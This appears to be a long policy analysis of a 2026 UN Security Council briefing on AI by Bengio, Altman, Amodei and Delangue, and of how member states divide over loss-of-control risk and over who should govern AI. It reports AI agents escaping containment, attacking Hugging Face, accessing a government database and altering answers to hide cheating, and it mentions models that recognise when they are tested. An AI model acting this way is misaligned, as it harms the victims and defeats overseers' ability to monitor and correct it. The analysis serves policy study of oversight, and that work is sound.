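Barrot chose company heads directly connected to the accidents: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei, and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Yoshua Bengio, the fourth briefer, co-chairs the Scientific Panel, which had published its findings on the Hugging Face attack two days earlier. Altman came to New York, while Amodei and Delangue spoke by video. People from AI companies had briefed the Council before, including Jack Clark of Anthropic in 2023 and Yann LeCun of Meta in 2024, but neither ran his company.

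No Chinese company briefed the Council. The accidents explain the choice of guests, but it left a gap in the discussion because several of the proposals would work only if Chinese developers also took part. The Council heard the Chinese government's position on AI, but not whether a Chinese company would let outsiders test its models or would report an accident to a foreign government. It also heard no answer to these questions from Google or xAI, whose leaders had agreed with Amodei's essay earlier that month.

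### Bengio on imminent danger and the race

Bengio told ambassadors that AI agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide cheating. He said these actions "would be crimes if committed by a human". The comparison shows diplomats how serious the behaviour was, but it leaves open who is responsible. Some of the Panel's critics would say that responsibility lies simply with OpenAI.

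He named three threats that no country could contain alone: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power, and loss of control. He had given the Council much the same list in September 2025. He had then asked governments to plan for disasters "even if their probability is small", but this time he told them the dangers were "real and imminent".

The events of the summer justify much of this change. His present-day examples in 2025 had been much milder, and in 2026 he could point to agents that had attacked a company. But "the dangers" covers all three threats, and they are not equally close. AI agents had already carried out cyberattacks by September 2026, whereas nobody had irreversibly lost control of an AI system. The Panel's brief gave no estimate of whether or when that might happen.

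Bengio criticized the companies most harshly, saying they admit that their products carry catastrophic risks but offer "no convincing technical solutions". He also rejected their explanation that competition forces them to keep going. "The race is not a law of nature," he said, but the result of the companies' own choices. The companies had said they would slow down if they could, and Bengio said that they can.

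He is right that nobody orders a company to train its next model. But a company that slows down alone may lose the lead to a less careful rival, and if so its caution achieves little. So each company can have a choice while the industry has a problem that no company can solve alone. The usual solution is a rule that binds all of them.

Stanciuc reports that Bengio proposed such a rule, calling for frontier AI to be licensed so that developers would need official permission. This was his own view, since the Panel may not recommend policies. Governments could license AI companies nationally, and because most of the leading developers are in the United States or China, two national systems would cover a large part of the frontier. A UN licence is much further off, because no UN body has the power to issue one and the High-level Advisory Body decided in 2024 not to propose an agency.

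A licensing authority would also need to know what to require of applicants. If Bengio is right that there are no convincing technical solutions, an honest regulator might have to refuse every application for the most advanced systems, at least for a time. Some supporters of licensing would welcome this, but governments should understand that it could happen.

### Are the companies' warnings marketing?

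Bengio acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt. The suspicion has some basis, because a company that says its product might endanger humanity is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful, which may appeal to investors. Strict rules may also benefit the largest companies, an objection raised against Clark's briefing in 2023.

Bengio answered that the dangerous behaviour is well documented and that independent experts have validated it. His answer is convincing on the incidents themselves, because the evidence does not come only from the companies that issue the warnings. Stanciuc reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days in its own timeline. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister disclosed on the day of the meeting that an OpenAI agent had accessed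 a government database of health statistics.

But a company can report a real accident and still exaggerate what it means for the future, and a record of past attacks can't rule that out. The companies' requests help in judging their motives. A company gives up nothing by making a vague appeal for regulation, but outside testing, compulsory reporting and limits that others can verify would all be expensive or embarrassing for it. Altman and Amodei did ask for some measures of this kind. This is evidence that they were not only advertising, though it would be stronger if either had accepted a specific limit on what his company may build.

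### Altman and Amodei on losing control

Altman told the Council, "We could lose control of the future to AI," according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Amodei said that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if people manage it badly, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). LeCun had assured the Council of the opposite in 2024. The September 2026 briefing showed diplomats that some company heads, and not only academics, worried about losing control of AI.

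Amodei listed two major risks, misuse and loss of control. He thought the second could arise if AI's capabilities grew faster than developers' ability to control them. This could happen gradually, and without a malicious AI, if a company's safeguards improved each year but fell further behind its models.

Newtalk's *Anthropic執行長：為確保AI安全 必要時將放慢腳步* (2026), which carries a report by the AFP news agency, says Amodei promised that Anthropic would slow down as needed to make sure each later AI technology was safe. Altman said that progress might accelerate greatly and called for extreme caution. In his view, the industry could not use AI's benefits, however large, to justify taking excessive risks and refusing to slow down.

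These promises leave the decision with the companies. A promise to slow down "as needed" depends on who judges the need, and the people at Anthropic who would judge it also want the company to succeed. Bengio's argument that companies can slow down is compatible with Amodei's promise, but Bengio also wanted governments to have a say.

Altman set a stricter condition by demanding strong evidence of safety before a company builds a system. OpenAI might have struggled to meet it that summer. Its agents attacked Hugging Face for days before OpenAI noticed, which raises doubts about whether it could monitor even its existing systems.

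Altman said that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". He wanted democratic processes and accountable governments to shape them, with cooperation between countries. He recalled that rival countries had sometimes come together when faced with a powerful new technology, and said this had to be one of those times. The word "alone" gives governments a share in the decisions but leaves open whether a company would have to drop a project if they objected.

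Altman also offered three principles: people must remain at the centre of decisions about AI, its benefits should be "by people and for people", and it should help individuals realise their potential. Few governments would object to these principles, but they would not help an engineer stop an AI agent. His practical requests were more useful. According to Xinhua, he wanted common standards for measuring what frontier AI can do and for assessing its risks. He also wanted secure channels through which governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure could warn one another about new vulnerabilities.

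### Amodei's three steps

Amodei called AI the top global security issue, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*, and suggested three areas for cooperation:

1. Countries could make narrow agreements that all of them can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.
2. They could set up systems to evaluate frontier AI and verify commitments, so that states know what the models can do and whether others are keeping their promises.
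3. They could adopt common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, together with a system for notifying one another of incidents that matter for global security.

The proposed ban is the easiest of these to explain, but it would probably change the least. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, already prohibits states from developing biological weapons, whatever tools they use. The treaty has no inspection system, so Amodei's second step would add more than his first. A ban would still have some value if it made governments require companies to block requests for help developing these weapons, or if it gave governments practice in verifying a limit on AI that none of them opposes.

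A ban on biological weapons also addresses only misuse, because an AI system that obeyed its users could still break it, while one that escaped its operators might never do anything involving biology. The third step does cover loss of control, but it depends on the quality of the tests. The Panel had warned in July that some models may recognise when they are being tested, so a common standard could give every country the same false reassurance.

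Amodei also spoke about benefits, saying that Anthropic had announced the discovery of a new molecular machine that could turn out to be a gene-editing mechanism, with possible uses in gene therapy. This shows why a narrow ban would be difficult. Governments will want AI that can make such discoveries, but the same skill in biology makes misuse possible.

### Delangue on secrecy and fear

Delangue, whose company OpenAI's agents had attacked, said the attack showed the need for more transparency and for stronger global standards on monitoring and disclosing incidents. He argued that companies should not keep increasingly capable systems entirely behind closed doors.

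He suggested that sharing full agent traces should be mandatory. A trace is the step-by-step record of what an agent did, including the text it produced and the commands it ran. Mandatory sharing could help settle disputes such as the one between the Panel and its critics over why OpenAI's agents behaved as they did, because outsiders would no longer depend on evidence the developer selected. But the trace of a successful cyberattack may contain a working attack method and the victim's private data, so a government might need to restrict who sees it at first.

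Delangue thought the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", by which he meant unequal access to it. Attackers may be better equipped than the people they attack, and a handful of companies and countries may have far more powerful AI than anyone else. He proposed wider use of open-source AI. This might well have helped a company like his defend itself, and it also suits Hugging Face's business of hosting models that other people share. It does less to address loss of control, for the same reasons that applied to LeCun's case for open models in 2024.

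Delangue also warned against fear-based stories about AI. He argued that humanlike descriptions and science-fiction images frighten the public and should not drive decisions. Barrot, who chaired the meeting, compared the state of AI to HAL 9000, the runaway computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The comparison supports Delangue's point because HAL is a character with motives and a voice, and a minister who expects something like HAL may overlook an agent that quietly cheats on a test.

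### What all four asked for

| Briefer | On AI incidents | On testing and standards | Other main proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | A common definition and a shared reporting mechanism | International agreements to promote technical ways of making AI safe by design | Licences for frontier AI |
| Altman | Fast, accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents | Common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks | No building without strong evidence of safety |
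| Amodei | Notification of incidents significant to global security | Common tests for misuse and loss of control, and ways to verify commitments | A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons |
| Delangue | Compulsory sharing of full agent traces | Stronger global standards for monitoring and disclosure | Wider use of open-source AI |

The four came closest to agreeing on the proposal to report incidents. This is a modest proposal, since a government can require reports without deciding whether AI might cause human extinction. The Advisory Body had proposed only voluntary sharing in 2024, but at least one of the four, Delangue, wanted it to be compulsory.

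The details would be harder to agree on. Amodei's threshold of significance for global security might exclude the attack on Hugging Face, which did little damage but was the sort of early warning that governments needed. A low threshold would catch more warnings, but it might overwhelm officials with reports of agents that got round minor restrictions. This is why Bengio's request for a common definition matters. Governments would also have to choose who receives the reports, and a company might be less frank if it expected its rivals to read them.

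### How governments replied

Barrot told the meeting that the world had to regulate AI as it had regulated the atom, to make the most of its potential and "avoid the worst". 尚 and 谭 report that he wanted AI's capabilities to develop no faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. He urged countries to draw up rules together within the UN, strengthen supervision and create a global mechanism for governing AI.

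His principle that safety must keep pace with capabilities is radical, because the Panel had just found that safeguards were advancing more slowly. Following it would require either much faster safety research or slower development. A mechanism that enforced it would need the power to delay a company's next AI model. Barrot's comparison with the atom does not show how to create such a mechanism, since the Advisory Body had found that nuclear governance was a poor model for AI.

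Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said the technology leaders briefing the Council had told governments that "it cannot be left to them to prevent disaster from befalling the world", ABC News reported. Governments could not ignore them, he said, "because they are right". He wanted governments to make sure that AI is safe and AI companies are transparent, and to get better at guarding against accidents. He argued that people would get AI's great benefits only with proper regulation.

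Britain's position had changed considerably since 2023, when its foreign secretary spoke only of unspecified "risks to humanity". Miliband openly accepted the companies' warning, but his argument relies heavily on their authority and will not persuade someone who thinks the warnings are marketing. The documented attacks would have been stronger evidence.

The views of the ten elected members are much harder to establish, because the press concentrated on the briefers and the permanent members. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis G. Brown II, gave one of the stronger warnings of that week at the UN, that "the cost of today's hesitation" must not become "tomorrow's catastrophe". The Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, does not say whether he was speaking in the Council or which catastrophe he meant. It also describes the key question for most world leaders as whether humans or machines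 should control life-and-death decisions. That question belongs to the older debate about weapons, so the briefers had probably not changed what most governments were focused on.

The permanent members had no common position either. The United States opposed new global structures for governing AI, China wanted every country to be free to choose its technology, and Russia wanted each state to decide on its own controls. Xinhua's English and Chinese reports on the meeting mention no decision or joint statement by the Council.

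In his October essay, Barrot was still optimistic, calling the meeting the first step in an international effort to regulate AI that would take time but was "irreversible". The Council's record is some reason for doubt, since it did not formally discuss AI again for 17 months after its July 2023 meeting.

### The Council in November 2026

The Council returned to AI on 24 November, in an open debate on conflict resolution in an era of rapid technological change. A UN preview carried by Global Issues introduces the subject with AI-assisted targeting, drones and disinformation. According to Xinhua's report of his speech, António Guterres did not return to loss of control either. Other states may have raised it, since countries outside the Council can speak in an open debate, but the theme and the main speech gave them no particular reason to.

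Some of September's proposals persisted without mention of loss of control, the danger that had prompted them. Guterres requested baselines and risk evaluations similar to the shared standards that Altman and Amodei had wanted, and he added that companies must be held accountable, as they are in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy. A government could support these measures because it worried about disinformation or weapons, and the resulting tests might cover those problems but miss a system that evades its operators. It would therefore matter for the Council to name loss of control as a risk.

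The Council's new informal expert group on technology, peace and security, which first met on 18 November, may prove useful. It somewhat resembles the working group on AI that Zeng Yi proposed in 2023, though it covers technology in general. The group cannot bind anyone, but regular meetings of experts could keep frontier AI under discussion when the country holding the presidency has other interests. For that, members would have to put it on the group's agenda alongside drones and the technology peacekeepers use.

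### Britain's Manchester Compact

Miliband had told the Council that Britain would put control of AI at the centre of its presidency of the Group of 20 (G20) in 2027 and seek a single set of global standards. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, expanded on the plan when questioned by the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of parliament. He said nations should agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems".

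The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) explains why Burnham thought this was urgent. After talking to AI companies and the AI Security Institute, the government body that studies and tests advanced AI, he believed that AI development might soon involve little or no human work. AI could then improve itself in ways that people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. Guatemala had named the same danger, recursive self-improvement, when it suggested red lines to the Council in 2025.

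Burnham wants governments to agree on four "guardrails" in a Manchester Compact:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public hear about them.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

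The first guardrail addresses loss of control more plainly than any Assembly resolution has. It is also the hardest to carry out, because nobody yet knows how to guarantee the result it describes. Governments can require the second and third, which are close to what the Council's briefers had asked for in September. The fourth is mostly about misuse.

The compact is still only a British aim, and its effect will depend largely on what the guardrails require in practice. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Britain has offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which would help governments that cannot test advanced models themselves.

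The G20 has some advantages over the Security Council for this purpose. It includes all five of the Council's permanent members and other large economies such as India, Brazil, Japan and the Republic of Korea, and its leaders can discuss commercial AI without first having to show that it threatens peace. But it works by consensus, so the United States could block strong wording there as easily as in the Council, and G20 agreements are not legally binding. Most UN members also have no seat of their own, so they could end up with standards for controlling AI that they had no part in writing, a complaint many of them already make about the technology.

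## How have member states divided over catastrophic-risk language?

When the Security Council first met on AI in July 2023, China was the only permanent member to warn that the technology might get beyond human control. By September 2026, France and Britain were giving that warning too. The United States, which had led the General Assembly's first AI resolution in 2024, now rejected global governance of AI altogether. Russia had opposed international oversight bodies from the start. Governments' statements suggest that they disagree more about who should have authority over AI than about how dangerous it is.

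### The United States

In 2023 the United States cautiously supported international work on AI. According to the UN Security Council's verbatim record, the US representative, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, said AI could spread disinformation, amplify bias and inequality, strengthen cyberattacks and worsen human rights abuses. He did not mention AI escaping human control. He wanted members to keep discussing "when and how to take action" against governments and others who misuse AI. He also asked them to endorse an American declaration that would make military use of AI accountable to a human chain of command.

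DeLaurentis did not offer the UN binding rules either. The domestic measures he listed included a federal standards agency's voluntary guidelines on AI risk, a White House "blueprint" of principles for protecting people's rights, and a meeting between President Joe Biden and leading AI companies.

Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, took much the same position at a meeting in December 2024. According to *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Remains a Force for Good*, an editorial from the US government broadcaster VOA, he began with benefits such as finding drugs against resistant bacteria and predicting natural disasters. He then warned that hackers could use AI to make cyberattacks more destructive and harder to trace, and that repressive regimes were using AI surveillance against journalists. In *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, Britain's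 statement at the same meeting, Kariuki thanked the United States for its leadership on AI governance.

The American position changed after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Michael Kratsios directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and spoke for the United States in the Council in 2025 and 2026. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he recalls that Vice President JD Vance used a 2025 summit in Paris to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity".

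In September 2025 Kratsios told members that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control" over AI. According to the United Nations summary, he listed "so-called 'existential risks'", social equity and "climate catastrophism" among the "ideological fixations" that he said endanger progress. He spoke for less than five minutes, according to the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a favourable commentary.

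Kratsios's best argument was about power. He said that broad overregulation encourages centralisation, stifles innovation and makes it more likely that people will use AI "for tyranny and conquest". An authority that could inspect every leading developer and stop its work would itself be very powerful, and a government that gained control of it could cripple its rivals. Yoshua Bengio, who wants far more regulation than Kratsios does, also counts concentrated power among AI's main risks.

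But the argument about tyranny is only a reason to keep the UN from controlling AI. Neither that argument nor calling the concern an ideological fixation gives any reason to think existential risk is imaginary. A government could believe that AI might escape human control and still not trust the UN to prevent it.

Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, replied that Kratsios had misrepresented what the UN was doing. NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* quotes him saying that the new mechanisms were "not top-down power grabs" and that regulation would stay with sovereign states. He was right about the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, neither of which can regulate anyone. But a year later António Guterres asked for a multilateral risk framework with independent oversight, so the Americans had some grounds to worry about what the UN might want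 next.

Kratsios was blunter at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the same month that the United States forced a vote in the Assembly on the Panel's members. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said, according to Boston Global Forum's *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). He instead proposed what the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) calls "real AI sovereignty", with the United States supplying its allies with advanced systems.

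The commercial interest is easy to see, since the White House put exports in the title of its announcement. American companies build many of the most capable models and would gain from selling them abroad under few international rules. Relying on an American company's AI also seems hard to reconcile with sovereignty.

Trump told the Assembly on 22 September 2026 that whoever wins at AI "wins". A government that sees AI mainly as a contest will see any shared limit as a possible handicap. In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) contrasts Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the approach of even China's leader, Xi Jinping. She describes the White House and its allies as "lonely" in insisting that American AI development must accelerate without ground rules from governments.

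The next day Kratsios told the Council that rapid progress in frontier AI was no reason to pause, as 尚 and 谭 report. The Center on International Cooperation also quotes his warning that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This position allows governments to discuss a danger as long as no one gains authority over anyone else.

If only the United States may regulate how OpenAI tests its agents, other countries affected by those agents have to depend on rules they had no part in making. Australia is one such country, because an OpenAI agent accessed a government health database there.

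### China

China's ambassador in 2023, Zhang Jun, compared AI to a "runaway horse", according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. The UN's English translation refers to preventing AI "from running away from us like a wild horse".

Another passage of his speech shows more clearly that Zhang was not talking only about weapons. He wanted governments to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur" and, as a separate item, that machines do not kill autonomously. He also said that humankind must be able to "press the pause button at critical moments", and that leading companies should avoid developing technologies that might have serious negative consequences.

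No other permanent member called for anything close to Zhang's pause button in 2023. A pause button is demanding, because people must be able to stop the system and must notice in time that it needs stopping. OpenAI took days to notice this in July 2026. Zhang asked for testing throughout an AI system's life, which would help, but he did not say who should decide when to pause.

In the same speech he accused certain developed countries of seeking "technological hegemony", forming exclusive clubs and obstructing other countries' progress. He wanted the UN to coordinate work on AI, with developing countries fully involved, but also wanted each country to be free to govern AI in line with its own conditions.

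Later Chinese speakers emphasized these complaints more. In December 2024 Fu Cong, Zhang's successor, told the Council that AI was not a pie for a small group of people to divide. He objected to "discriminatory barriers based on ideological differences" and to imposing rules on others, according to China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024).

Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese vice foreign minister, spoke immediately after Kratsios in September 2025 and called for AI to remain under human control. He said the world urgently needed a consensus on governing AI so that it would be "for good and for all", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025). NBC News reported that he also opposed "unilateralism and protectionism" and supported a central role for the UN. According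 to the Chinese Foreign Ministry (2025), he argued the next day, when the Assembly launched the Global Dialogue, that every country has a right to develop AI and that nobody should use it to maintain hegemony.

China kept up this argument in 2026. In *Remarks by China’s Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, Fu (2026) told a group of states cooperating on AI capacity-building that global governance "must keep pace with the times". According to China Daily (2026), he said that summer that China would consult other countries through the UN on the future of AI governance, guided by openness, open-source cooperation and shared benefits.

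At the Council in September 2026, Fu asked governments to give equal weight to development and security. According to Xinhua's report of his speech, *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), he opposed "small circles" in technology and pressure on countries to take sides. He said these would split technical standards, make systems incompatible and create a hidden danger to global security. He wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, which he said should not become a game for rich countries and rich people.

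China's strongest point is about standards. If two groups of countries test AI in different ways and do not trust each other's results, neither can easily warn the other about a dangerous system. A government that believes the rules exist to hold its country back also has a strong reason to evade them. This would matter a great deal for loss of control, because one careless developer could cause it even if all the others were careful.

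China also has plenty to gain. A rule against American restrictions on technology and investment would directly help Chinese companies. Fu told the Council that a new intergovernmental organisation for AI cooperation had been founded in Shanghai on China's initiative, and invited other countries to join. A critic could reasonably suspect that China prefers global governance that it hosts.

China wants a global framework, but it also wants every country to choose its own AI and rules, and it encourages open-source models, which nobody can recall once they have been downloaded. A framework consistent with all of these aims might require very little of Chinese developers.

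### Russia

In 2023, Russia's representative, Dmitry Polyanskiy, doubted that the Council should be discussing AI. He said the choice of forum was "not obvious to us", and that Britain's concept note listed a "disparate set of technological trends" without showing how AI was connected to peace and security.

To prove his point, Polyanskiy had asked an AI system whether AI was a threat to peace. It answered that AI "can pose certain threats to international peace and security" and gave cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation as examples. He concluded that the supposed connection was "somewhat artificial" and that AI agreed with him, although the answer he had just read out was nearly the opposite.

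His argument about timing was better. He said that far more about AI was still unknown than known, so governments should first establish what the risks were and how large, through a professional, scientific discussion that would probably last years. He also thought it would be counterproductive for the Council to duplicate the work of specialised groups already working on autonomous weapons and the security of information technology.

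He then argued that the main source of danger was AI's "unscrupulous champions" among the "so-called advanced democracies", rather than AI itself. He accused American intelligence services of interfering with technology companies, and said that algorithms block inconvenient truths. He also spoke at length about inequality, pointing out that 89 per cent of people in Europe had internet access, compared with 25 per cent in low-income countries.

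Polyanskiy wanted governments to lead in regulating AI after years of lagging behind private companies. But he opposed "supranational oversight bodies" and any attempt by one country to impose its rules on others. He said sovereign states could reach universal agreements only through dialogue on an equal footing. His example of good practice was a non-binding code of ethics that Russia's major technology companies had written. That example is hard to reconcile with his demand for government leadership.

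At a meeting in September 2025, Russia's representative said that AI could add up to $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030 but might take over nearly 40 per cent of jobs. The representative also said that rich countries would benefit most, which could lead to social tension and new conflicts. Russia took the opposite position to the United States on existential risk, so it does not belong with the governments that dismiss the danger.

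A year later Russia's deputy representative said that reducing AI's risks meant, above all, ensuring human control over its functions. The representative added that each state should decide on these controls for itself, and that international dialogue should be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus. "Intergovernmental" was pointed, since the heads of three AI companies had just briefed the Council.

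Russia's best reason for waiting is that rules need the consent of the states expected to follow them. A government that never agreed to a limit on AI may ignore it, and outsiders may struggle to find out. But the case for waiting has weakened now that the Scientific Panel, whose members Russia voted to appoint, has called the control of advanced agents an unsolved problem.

Requiring consensus also means that a single government that hosts a reckless developer could block an agreement everyone else wants. Russia can already veto any binding decision in the Council, so it has little to fear from a vote there. Its insistence on consensus has more effect in bodies where it would otherwise have one vote among many.

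Critics believe Russia wants to act without constraints. France told the 2023 meeting that disinformation campaigns were accompanying Russia's war against Ukraine, and warned that AI would intensify information warfare. Poland's president said in 2025 that his country faced increasingly intense attacks, "mainly" from Russia, and cited more than 100,000 confirmed incidents in 2024. Russia has also voted against the Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons and military AI. None of this proves that its objections are insincere, but Russia would probably find strict international oversight inconvenient.

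### Coding the permanent members' statements

The table below sorts the permanent members' statements at the four formal meetings devoted to AI by what each speaker said about control:

- "Loss of control" means that the speaker described AI in general, and not only weapons, getting beyond human control, or endorsed such a warning.
- "Weapons" means that the speaker asked for human control only over weapons or other military uses.
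- "Misuse" means that the speaker named dangers that come mainly from what people do with AI, and did not ask for human control.
- "Opposes UN governance" means that the speaker rejected international authority over AI or wanted states to decide on controls nationally. A statement can have this code as well as one of the others.

The word "existential" alone does not count as a reference to loss of control, because speakers have used it about weapons and disinformation. "Unclear" means that the wording could fit more than one code. "Not named" means only that the speaker did not name loss of control. A dash marks a statement that was not coded.

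| Member | July 2023 | December 2024 | September 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Weapons | Misuse | Misuse; opposes UN governance | Opposes UN governance |
| China | Loss of control | – | Unclear | Weapons |
| Russia | Misuse; opposes UN governance | – | Unclear | Unclear; opposes UN governance |
| France | Misuse | Not named | Not named | Loss of control |
| United Kingdom | Misuse | Not named | Misuse | Loss of control |

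The codes for 2023 are based on the verbatim record. Several later codes are based on official summaries or press reports, which may omit a sentence that would change the code.

China's statement of September 2026 was the hardest to classify. According to Xinhua's report, Fu called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation to deal with AI's "endogenous and derivative" risks. An endogenous risk comes from inside the technology, which could mean an AI system pursuing goals its makers never intended or a more ordinary problem such as biased output. Fu also said that humans must always keep the final power of decision, but in a passage about military AI.

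China's speaker asked for human control only over military uses, so the coding rule puts his statement under "Weapons". A reader who took "endogenous" to include misaligned AI would code it as "Loss of control" instead, which would make China look much more consistent from 2023 to 2026. Under either code, China's wording was plainer in 2023, although the evidence that AI agents can evade their operators was far stronger by 2026.

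The American row shows no mention of loss of control in any coded statement, under either Biden or Trump. In 2025, the United States began to reject international authority over AI and to mock the language of existential risk. Its position on governance therefore changed much more than the dangers it named.

### States that name the danger and want common rules

The states that have named loss of control as a risk and asked for common rules do not form a bloc. They include the Republic of Korea, an American ally, and Belarus, a Russian ally, as well as Guatemala, which asked for red lines, and Mozambique, which asked for a conditional treaty. France and Britain did the same in 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face.

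France and Britain both make a good argument that an AI system that escapes in one country can do damage in another, so national rules protect people only if other countries have them too. They have not agreed on a remedy. France wants rules drawn up within the UN, while Britain is working through the Group of 20.

Self-interest may also play a part. A country without a leading AI company gives up little by limiting what such companies may build, and gains influence over an industry based elsewhere. This explanation fits Guatemala better than Britain or France, which both have AI industries to protect.

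A government can also want international rules without naming loss of control. In September 2025, Panama's foreign minister urgently called for an international regulatory framework to ensure transparency, equal access and effective regulation. Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, strongly supported international cooperation on AI the day after Kratsios rejected centralised control.

### States that put access first

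Many more governments, especially in Africa, have used the UN to ask for a share in the technology. Algeria's foreign minister told the Council in 2025 that Africa's internet coverage was 38 per cent, against a global average of more than 68 per cent. He also said that Africa refused to be "transformed into a lab rat" for testing new technologies.

Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, drew on African history to make this argument. He said Africa had always suffered "in the wake of every critical invention", citing the technology used to enslave Africans and the gunpowder that killed them in later centuries. He wanted a global framework to limit the harm from a few countries and companies having immense power over everyone else.

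These governments do not necessarily think AI is safe. Kabba described a catastrophe brought about by technology, but it had already happened to Africans, while other people were in full control of the machines. For a country with that history, a warning that humanity might lose control of AI raises the question of which part of humanity controls it now.

Their case for access is strong, and it also serves their interests, since they are asking for money, computing power and training. Some of this would also help with loss of control. For example, a regulator with its own specialists could test foreign AI before people in that country came to depend on it. But access to AI does not by itself let anyone stop it. A government that puts access first may also be reluctant to support limits on the most capable models if it expects them to keep it behind.

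China has courted these states successfully. Its speakers regularly defend both the UN's central role and the rights of developing countries, while the United States offers its allies American technology and asks them to reject global governance. China gives up little by offering poorer countries a say in how AI is governed, which the United States does not offer them.

### Is the disagreement about the danger or about who governs it?

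Member states' concern about losing control of AI does not closely match their support for international authority over it, which suggests that they are not divided mainly over the danger. Russia and the United States took opposite positions on existential risk in 2025, but both reject international authority over AI. China was the first permanent member to name loss of control, yet it wants each country to keep its own rules. Panama asked for an international framework mainly for transparency and fair access.

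If governments were divided over the danger itself, the new evidence about AI agents in summer 2026 should have changed their positions. It did lead France and Britain to begin naming loss of control, but neither had opposed international cooperation before. The American, Chinese and Russian positions on governance changed little after the attack on Hugging Face.

Press accounts also describe the division as one over authority. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* reported that members in 2025 disagreed on whether to centralise governance or leave it to national frameworks. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) contrasted the United States' rejection of international controls with China's call for shared governance. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) drew a similar contrast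 and added that China was not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework.

The two questions are related, however. A government that expected AI to kill everyone within ten years would presumably accept inspectors it would otherwise refuse. When the United States says the UN should have no authority over AI, it may also mean that the danger is too small to justify the loss of freedom. Governments also have a motive to play the danger down if they dislike the UN, or to play it up if they want a stronger one. Kratsios's dismissal of existential risk in 2025 could be a reason for US opposition to UN authority or a result of it.

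The talks between the United States and China are the best evidence that a government can take catastrophic AI risk seriously and still refuse to let the UN govern AI. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reports that by mid-September 2026, concern about catastrophic risks to humanity had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's next meeting with Xi. Axios reported that month that the United States had announced a regular dialogue on AI with China and a channel for discussing incidents. The Center on International Cooperation describes the result as a narrow deal on AI incidents. In the same month, Kratsios told the Security Council that dialogue must not become governance.

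The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to a commentary by the columnist Catherine Thorbecke, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while the Chinese account said AI should remain "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

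These talks show that the United States will discuss AI's dangers with its main rival outside the UN. They do not prove that either government expects to lose control of AI. An incident channel could prevent one country from mistaking an escaped agent for a deliberate attack by the other, but it would be just as useful for cyberattacks that people carry out with AI.

This is both helpful and awkward for the UN. So many leading developers are in these two countries that a warning passed directly between their governments might prevent more harm than a resolution supported by all 193 members. If the two governments agreed on what counts as an AI incident, others could adopt the same definition at the Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation suggests that such separate efforts "might eventually meet" in the UN's universal processes.

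For now, a country such as Australia has no guaranteed place in the channel. China's most concrete agreement on AI incidents is with one other country, although it has told the UN for three years that a few countries should not decide the future of AI among themselves.

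## Could the Security Council act on loss of control, and should it?

The UN Charter already allows the Security Council to order every UN member to guard against loss of control of AI. The order would need nine votes and no veto, and in December 2026 the United States would almost certainly veto it. The Council also has weaker options, some of which no permanent member can block.

### From a threat to the peace to a binding order

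The Charter sets out the route in stages:

1. Under Article 35, any UN member may bring the Council a dispute, or a situation that might lead to international friction. Article 34 allows the Council to investigate it.
2. Under Article 39, the Council decides whether something threatens the peace or has already broken it, or whether a state has committed aggression. This finding opens up the powers in Chapter VII.
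3. The Council may then order sanctions and similar measures under Article 41 or, as a last resort, authorise force under Article 42.

The Council can skip the first stage and put the finding and the measures in one resolution.

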